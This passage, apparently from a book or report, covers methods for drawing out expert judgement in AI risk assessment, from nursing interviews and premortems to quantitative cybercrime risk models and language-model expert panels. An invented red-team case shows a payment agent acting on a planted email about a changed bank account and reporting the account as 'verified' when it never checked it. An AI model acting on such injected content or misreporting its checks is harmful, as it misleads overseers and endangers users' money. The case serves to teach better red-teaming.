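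Nursing textbooks of the time tended to list signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. Militello used the interviews to sort the signs and to reconstruct how nurses combined them. An experienced nurse watched more closely when she saw one or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly. If she saw two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour, she usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. If she saw any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, she called a doctor at once. The interviews had turned the nurses' tacit knowledge into something close to a formal model, which a hospital could print on a card.

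Militello found few differences between how the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones assessed babies, though she had expected more. She suggests that the newer nurses, who all had at least two years in nursing, may already have learned what they needed. With so few newer nurses, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it does suggest that a company should not assume only its most senior testers are worth interviewing.

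Training based on such interviews seems to work. Brown and her co-authors cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies that found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with this training would do better than about 80 per cent of people in the comparison groups. This is evidence that the interviews recover useful knowledge overall, though some individual cues may still be wrong. Direct evidence from nursing is sparse, and *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* reports a search that found only eight separate studies using the method.

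### Thinking aloud

Interviews depend on memory, and by then the expert usually knows how the case turned out. Thinking aloud avoids both problems, because the person says whatever passes through her mind while she works. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot used this method with chess players. He found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, before any long calculation, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones.

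K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can say their passing thoughts aloud without disturbing them, but that having to explain those thoughts changes how they think. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supports this. Thinking aloud generally slowed people down without making them more or less accurate, while asking for explanations tended to change their performance, often for the better. An observer who wants to know how a tester normally works should therefore remind her to keep talking but never ask her to explain her thoughts.

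Thinking aloud can record only what a person is aware of thinking. A tester who recognises a suspicious answer at a glance may say "that's odd" and nothing more. That remark is still useful, because its timestamp lets an interviewer return to it in the transcript and ask what was on the screen.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a technique Klein devised, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, and the team uses the list to improve the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a popular project can do so without seeming disloyal, because the exercise requires everyone to find fault.

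In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people explained an event more fully when told it was certain than when told it was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. They found that the premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more, which is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Neither study showed that the reasons people gave were the ones that cause real projects to fail, or that teams using premortems have fewer failures.

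Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have run a premortem by asking its testers to imagine that the company had withdrawn the update within a week, and to write down why. Some might have written that the model flattered people, but others would probably have described problems that never occurred. A premortem is therefore better for producing hypotheses to test than for deciding whether to launch.

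### Near misses in aviation and AI

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington after the crew and controllers understood the same clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected accounts of things that nearly went wrong from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA's analysts can call the person who sent a report for more detail, and they remove names and other identifying facts before adding the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation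 if the person reported it promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

These protections matter because much of what experts know involves breaking rules. Hoffman writes that all practitioners in complex workplaces have knowledge and strategies that official documents do not contain, and that many of these depart from what practitioners are supposed to do. A pilot who takes such a shortcut, or an engineer who gives an AI agent more access than the policy allows, is unlikely to tell someone who can punish them for it.

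The Aviation Safety Reporting System has produced many warnings about particular hazards, but its effect on safety is hard to measure because nobody can run a controlled trial of it and flying has become safer for many other reasons. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is also a poor measure of how often something happens, since a rise may only reflect more willingness to report.

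AI has nothing that closely resembles ASRS. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press coverage, so they mostly contain harm that has happened and attracted attention. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition of these incidents mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law would not normally require a report if a tester stopped an agent just before it deleted a customer's files. Companies also publish accounts of failures, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, but they choose which failures to describe.

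A confidential reporting system like aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would be harder to run for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but perhaps a dozen people have tested a given unreleased model, so removing a reporter's name may not hide their identity. A detailed report of a weakness can also show an attacker how to exploit it. An independent body could hold the full reports and publish only the general pattern, though other developers would then learn less.

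### An invented interview

In an invented example, a company is testing an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. The agent has resisted all 200 scripted attacks in which a fake email asks it to send money to a new bank account. But a red-teamer who has worked with it for two days tells her manager she wouldn't trust it with money. She can't say why, except that it seems "too sure of itself".

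A colleague asks her to choose the moment when she felt most uneasy, and they open the log. On Monday, she had sent the agent an email saying a supplier had changed banks, and had asked it only to summarise the inbox. On Tuesday, she had asked it to prepare the week's payments, which she then cancelled. She first felt uneasy that day, while reading the agent's report. The colleague goes through both days with her line by line.

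| What she said at first | What the colleague asked | What they found in the log |
|---|---|---|
| It was too sure of itself | Which words gave you that impression? | Monday's email *said* the account had changed; the agent's saved notes state it as a fact |
| It had stopped being careful | What had it done before that it didn't do this time? | It did not consult the supplier directory, as it had before every earlier payment |
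| The report was too tidy | What would a new tester have missed? | The report calls the account "verified", but the agent never verified it |

Another person could look for these three cues without sharing the tester's unease. One explanation the cues suggest is that the agent may treat its own notes as more trustworthy than the emails they came from. The 200 scripted attacks could not have revealed this, because each put the false email and the payment request in the same session.

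The colleague writes a new test case that separates the two by a day. The agent fails if it prepares a payment to the new account without consulting the directory. Before anyone runs the test, the red-teamer predicts the agent will fail at least 8 of 40 two-day runs but no more than 1 of 40 same-day runs. She also predicts it will fail more often when its notes omit that the information came from an email.

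If the agent passes all 40 two-day runs, the result counts against her explanation. A true failure rate of 20 per cent would produce this result only about once in 7,500 attempts. The result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent, which is high for a system that handles money. She may also have misidentified the cause of her unease, as Polanyi's subjects did when they anticipated the shocks correctly but named the wrong syllables. If the agent fails often, but at the same rate whatever its notes contain, she has found a real weakness and explained it wrongly.

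If a prediction were confirmed, the company's evaluation staff would vary the supplier, the wording and the delay to find out how widespread the problem is, and its engineers would look for a fix. In Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI red team, compares the team to an indicator light and says that the full workup comes from measurement and evaluations.

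### What the conversion loses

Some of this knowledge never becomes a cue that a beginner can use. Militello's list of early signs includes the "look of the baby", which only an experienced nurse can use. Her nurses also judged each sign in the context of the particular baby, and checked the chart for harmless explanations before they worried. A checklist usually keeps the sign but drops much of this context. The invented test case is similarly limited, since it covers only one weakness of one agent. Engineers may fix how the agent handles bank details while it still relies too readily on its notes about delivery addresses. The red-teamer might notice this remaining weakness, which the test would not detect.

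A company that replaces its testers with the tests they inspired will therefore stop discovering new problems. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar point about security standards on Microsoft Research's podcast. He would let standards take an organisation 80 or 90 per cent of the way, and then have its staff use their judgement on what they know is important but the standards leave out.

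Interviews can also lead people to invent reasons for their judgments without realizing it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap, and many justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. A red-teamer pressed to explain her unease could invent a cue in the same way.

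An interviewer's questions can steer experts towards stories in which they were right. In one of Hoffman's ready-made questions, the interviewer tells experts that their unusual judgements probably become more accurate with experience, then asks for an example. Few people would reply with a story about being wrong. Another of his questions, about a time when the expert noticed something that others did not, is safer because the interviewer then asks whether the expert was right. Interviewers can check AI testers' memories more easily than nurses', because complete logs show whether a remembered cue was present, though not whether the tester was responding to it.

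### Testing a recovered cue

Brown and her co-authors say the critical decision method suits discovery and early theory development, not confirmation. In their view, the researcher should work out how an expert reached a decision without judging whether it was valid. Someone else therefore has to find out whether the expert's cues predict anything.

They must start with a definition clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. Militello had two raters independently code a sample of her interviews. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for which cues were present but only 0.50 for what the nurses did. In the invented case, two raters would probably agree on when "the notes omit the source" applies, but not on when "too sure of itself" does.

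The assessor then needs cases in which nothing went wrong. According to *Impact of Physician Characteristics on Late-Onset Sepsis (LOS) Evaluation in the NICU*, between 2 and 5 per cent of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care develop a late-onset infection, and the signs are often subtle or nonspecific. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 babies become infected, and that a cue appears in 30 of them and in a tenth of the other 960. A researcher who asked only about infected babies would find the cue in three-quarters of cases and might think it nearly decisive. But 96 uninfected babies would also have it, so only 24 per cent of babies with the cue would be infected. The cue would still be useful, because only about 1 per cent of babies without it would be infected.

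The people who look for the cue should not know how each case ended, and the cases should be new, because a cue drawn from a handful of memorable incidents will fit those incidents. With enough cases, the assessor can also add the recovered cues to the formal model and check whether the tester's own unease still improves its predictions. If it does, she is noticing something that didn't come out in the interview, and it is worth interviewing her again about the cases she got right and the improved model got wrong.

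## Turning expert judgements into risk estimates

For the most serious AI risks, assessors have no cases on which to test a cue. They may still have to decide whether a model is safe to release, so some ask experts for numerical estimates and combine them in a quantitative risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in managing AI risks, set out a way to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They have tried it mainly on cybercrime.

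### From a scenario to a sum of money

The modeller starts by choosing an attacker, a target and a kind of attack, such as a criminal gang that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. The expected damage in a year is the number of gangs multiplied by the number of attacks each one attempts that year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack.

| | Without AI | With AI |
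|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $10 million | $19.8 million |

The expected damage nearly doubles, even though none of the four inputs rises by more than a quarter. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who puts all four inputs a quarter too high will overestimate the damage by a factor of about 2.4.

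The modeller usually splits an attack into steps, such as getting into the network, running a program there and copying the files, and multiplies the chances of success at each step. Experts must estimate each step for attackers who have already completed the one before. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at any step 90 per cent of the time, while the others succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average chance at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying this over three steps gives 12.5 per cent. But the gangs that get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so the true chance of completing all three is 36.5 per cent. An expert who forgets this will greatly underestimate the chance that the attack succeeds.

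Modellers can estimate the risk without AI from crime statistics and incident reports, then ask a specialist to review the results. They have no such records of AI's effect, so they ask experts to infer it from benchmarks. Each expert looks at a benchmark task and imagines an AI model that reliably solves it and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then gives a range for how likely a criminal gang with full access to that model would be to complete a given step of its plan. Experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark results to risk. A computer then runs many simulations, each drawing random values from one expert's ranges to calculate the damage. This produces a spread of possible totals in which every expert counts equally.

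### What the structure lets in and keeps out

Practitioners can help choose scenarios, review the figures for a world without AI, and estimate AI's effect. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and made up reasons for them. For example, they raised the chance that attackers could run their own programs on a victim's machines from 50 to 85 per cent, and the reviewer suggested 60. He also objected to the other two false figures. But he was only one person, and they had warned him that some values might be false, so the test is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch honest mistakes.

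Splitting an attack into steps can also discard what practitioners know, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has responded to hundreds of break-ins may have a good sense of how often a type of gang gets in, without being able to list every way it does so. Suppose the model includes two ways in, fake emails and unpatched software, and each works 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. If a third way that nobody listed also works 10 per cent of the time, independently of the first two, the true figure is about 27 per cent. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term for omitted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the model simple. They do advise against splitting a step if experts could estimate the whole more accurately.

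The steps leave out other knowledge too. Each step either succeeds or fails, so a responder who knows that clumsy break-ins leave traces that later get gangs caught can't enter this anywhere. The cyber models also leave out defenders who change their methods in response to AI. The models use only two benchmarks, and neither tests the ability to deceive people, so experts must judge how well an AI model would write fraudulent emails from how well it solves programming puzzles. An expert can mention such problems in the written reasons for an estimate, but the calculation uses only the numbers.

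### Four questions for each estimate

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' numerical estimates. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and they revise their answers over several rounds. Murray and colleagues use a variant called IDEA, which stands for its four stages:

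1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence alone and writes down estimates and reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their answers, concentrating on the largest disagreements and on any different readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, private estimate. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their mind.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

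For each quantity, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the two extremes. A security engineer might answer 20 per cent, 60 per cent, 35 per cent and "80 per cent confident". Starting with the extremes makes her consider why the value might be low or high before she gives a best guess. She also chooses her own confidence level, because people who have to give a 90 per cent range usually make it too narrow.

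There is some evidence that IDEA works. In a 2018 study of the Great Barrier Reef, Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people use it to predict 14 environmental outcomes that the researchers could later check. The groups' combined estimates were nearly always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. But these were fairly ordinary events, and the result may not hold for events that have never happened.

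### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA does not require the organisers to treat some experts as better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, by first testing the experts on questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a median, a value that the answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These three values divide the scale into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers.

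The calibration score measures how closely the expert's record matches those shares. If *s* is the share of answers that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have, the discrepancy *I* is the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals. With *N* questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* × *I*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a record at least this bad. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are relative to an even spread of probability over all plausible values. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

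In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each answer ten test questions. They then estimate what percentage of attempted frauds will succeed next year if criminals have a new AI tool.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
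| Performance weight | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Estimate of successful frauds (90% range) | 10% (2 to 30) | 15% (5 to 30) | 60% (55 to 65) |

Carla sounds the most confident, but seven of the ten true answers fell outside her 90 per cent ranges. Her narrow ranges give her the highest information score, though not nearly high enough to make up for her poor calibration.

Cooke's method averages the experts' whole distributions, not just their best guesses. With equal weights, and with the probability spread evenly between each expert's stated values, the combined median is 22 per cent and the 90 per cent range runs from 3 to 64. With performance weights, the median is 13 per cent and the range runs from 2 to 30. If 14 per cent of the frauds eventually succeed, both ranges will have contained the answer, but the second will have been much more useful because it is narrower.

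Ten questions are too few to rank Ana and Ben reliably. If one more true answer had fallen just inside Ben's range instead of above it, his calibration score would have been 0.83 and his weight about 65 per cent. But the combined median would have risen only from 13 to 14 per cent, because he and Ana roughly agree. Almost all of the benefit comes from excluding Carla, but excluding her is a serious mistake if she is the only one who understands the new tool.

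Performance weights look better when researchers judge them on the same questions that set the weights, so a fair test needs separate questions. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 professional studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined calibration with information. Their ranges were much narrower but somewhat less well calibrated on the remaining questions. An assessor who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights.

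Weighting experts by performance sometimes gives much the same estimate as weighting them equally. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) re-examined an expert panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted median of 120 millimetres.

### Two panels on AI and cybercrime

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried IDEA on a single step, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it at a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated how that chance would change if an AI model could solve each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles.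 The fastest human teams had taken seven minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35 per cent, and a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65 per cent. The organisers had invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the organisers excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked.

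The experts worked in two groups, which saw the same evidence but reached very different estimates. For the hardest task, the final estimates were 70, 70 and 75 per cent in one group and 38 and 38 per cent in the other. The mean is about 58 per cent, although no expert gave a figure between 38 and 70 per cent. The more worried group reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve such puzzles. The other group thought that real malware development is messier than the puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

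The more sceptical group was making much the same point as engineers who distrust coding benchmarks. It may have been right, but there is no outcome to check it against. The discussions also made the estimates less independent. After discussing the easiest task, which nobody expected to matter much, the two groups gave similar answers. Their answers diverged as the tasks became harder and each group settled on its own argument. The five estimates for the hardest task may therefore contain little more information than two would.

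In a larger study nine months later, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They approached 43 experts. Nine accepted, and they worked on only one model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of figures, and then revise them after a discussion.

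The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many gangs would attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities have an upper limit of 100 per cent. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. A few very high answers raised the mean total risk above the middle half of the results, so a decision maker who saw only the mean would be relying heavily on the most alarmed experts.

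Some experts seemed to recognise when they held an unusual view, and gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's, but others hardly did. Across experts, the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for the world with AI was a third of their figure for the world without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. One advantage of collecting the estimates separately is that a facilitator can ask about such answers.

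The nine models suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and most of those figures did not come from human experts.

### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. In some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

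The simulated experts also gave some odd estimates, sometimes assigning a lower risk to a more capable AI model. In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculated damage was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they had also given much narrower ranges for the world with AI, which excluded the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. A reader who saw only the totals could mistake this effect for evidence that AI makes such attacks less damaging.

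Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They asked panels of five simulated experts to predict AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the other agents' scores. The two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using real knowledge about them.

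The stated ranges were much less reliable than the best guesses, and contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do with an AI model, for which the researchers had no true answers.

The researchers also repeated the workshop on malicious software with simulated experts. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from the more worried group by 5 points. A simulated panel can therefore closely resemble one human group even when nobody knows whether that group was right.

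Simulating five experts is a poor substitute for asking five people. In the ransomware study, changing the character a model played moved its first estimates by 2.4 points on average, while changing the model moved them by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, estimates differed by only 0.5 points between characters but still by 4.4 between models. An assessor who wants a range of opinions should therefore use several models rather than one model in several roles. Even then, the models can draw on what practitioners have published but not on what a responder noticed last week and never wrote down.

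Simulated panels are most useful for finding faults in the questions. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that both of their simulated panels gave surprisingly low estimates for ransom payments. The briefing had stated that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts had multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. Repeating the question with a human panel would have meant persuading busy people to return.

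### False precision

The main objection to turning judgements into numbers is that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. The figure of 58 per cent from the workshop on malicious software doesn't show the disagreement over whether hacking puzzles matter at all. More detail can make this worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, some of whom doubted that the available data justify complicated models. A model with many steps looks thorough, but its result can depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. It also needs more assumptions about how its inputs are related. Five inputs have 10 possible pairwise relationships and ten have 45, but most current models treat the inputs as independent.

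The models also leave out many possible attacks, so workshop participants suggested treating many of the totals as lower bounds. This is reasonable only if the estimates for the included attacks are not too high, and the human experts' answers on ransomware give some reason to worry that they are.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that people who refuse to give them still act on guesses, which nobody can check. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is very hard to refute. If a model instead predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers have to find out what went wrong. Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to locate. Without them, the two groups of cybersecurity experts might have agreed that AI would "help" criminals and never discovered that they disagreed about what the benchmark measured.

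This reply is convincing only if somebody checks the estimates. The virologists' mistake about novices was discovered only because they had given percentages that a laboratory trial could test. Nobody has yet compared the cyber models' predictions with outcomes in this way. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, which would test individual steps in the models. Researchers could test the models' total risk estimates against crime statistics, but AI models, attackers and defences all change at once, so it would be hard to say which caused a rise or fall.

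The precision an estimate needs also depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can disagree widely about total damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement is enough to decide where to spend money, but an assessor deciding whether a risk is just below a legal limit would need a credible upper bound. A company that publishes such estimates should at least show each expert's range and reasons along with the average, so that readers can see when the experts are split into two groups.

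### Test questions without a catastrophe

Assessors who use Cooke's method have no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so they need other test questions. General-knowledge questions, such as the length of a river, show whether experts' ranges tend to be too narrow but not whether the experts know anything about AI. Questions about unpublished facts from the same field are better. An assessor could ask a cyber panel how many victims paid a ransom last quarter, before the figures come out, or how often an agent succeeded in a test whose results are unpublished.

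Test questions can reward the wrong skill even when they are good and in the right field. Questions about malware favour engineers and questions about ransoms favour people who study criminal markets, so whoever writes the questions partly decides which experts get the most weight. Expertise is often limited to particular tasks, so it would be safer to test experts on each part of a model and weight them separately for each. A single score per person would hide, for example, that the virologists estimated the novices' success rate badly but apparently did better on AI's effect on it. However, separate weights would require experts to answer many more test questions when they already have 50 sets of figures to produce.

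Test questions also cannot reveal every kind of bias. An employee of an AI company has no reason to slant an answer about last quarter's ransom payments, but may have a reason to slant an estimate of the danger of the company's next model. If that employee had an excellent calibration score, the biased estimate would get more weight.

Weighting experts by their performance may change the estimated probability of a catastrophe very little. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, giving extra weight to the more accurate forecasters would have left the average estimate of long-run dangers roughly unchanged. The method is more useful for the parts of a scenario that researchers can observe, such as how often an attacker gets past a particular safeguard. An assessor can test experts on those parts, weight their judgements by the results, and state that the remaining steps rest on untested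 judgement.
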